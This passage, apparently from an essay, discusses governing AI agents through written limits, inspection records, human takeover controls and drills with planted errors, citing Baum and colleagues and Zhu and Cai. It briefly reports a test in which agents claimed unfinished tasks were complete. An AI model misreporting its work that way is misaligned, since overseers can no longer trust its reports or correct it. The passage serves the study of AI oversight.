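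Written limits can also create an illusion of control. A company may keep neat instructions and inspection records that have no effect on what its agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this objection, and say that their approach makes the illusion easier to identify but does not prevent it. They also accept that reading records and revising instructions takes time and attention, and that people without support will fail at it, so making an overworked clerk a writer of rules does not help if the clerk is still overworked.

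The technology may not be ready either. Baum and colleagues cite a live test that found 11 kinds of failure in agents, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if software can't make it follow its instructions and keep readable records. This advice is consistent but offers little help to a company already using such an agent.

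Baum and colleagues want limits to complement human intervention, since some limits specify when a human must step in. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest as a rule of thumb that an agent should get more freedom only where there is evidence of limited authority, reliable failure detection, safe recovery and suitable human control. They warn that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. The payments company might therefore raise its $15,000 cap after the clerk has caught most of the planted errors and stopped the agent in several drills, and lower it again if the results get worse.
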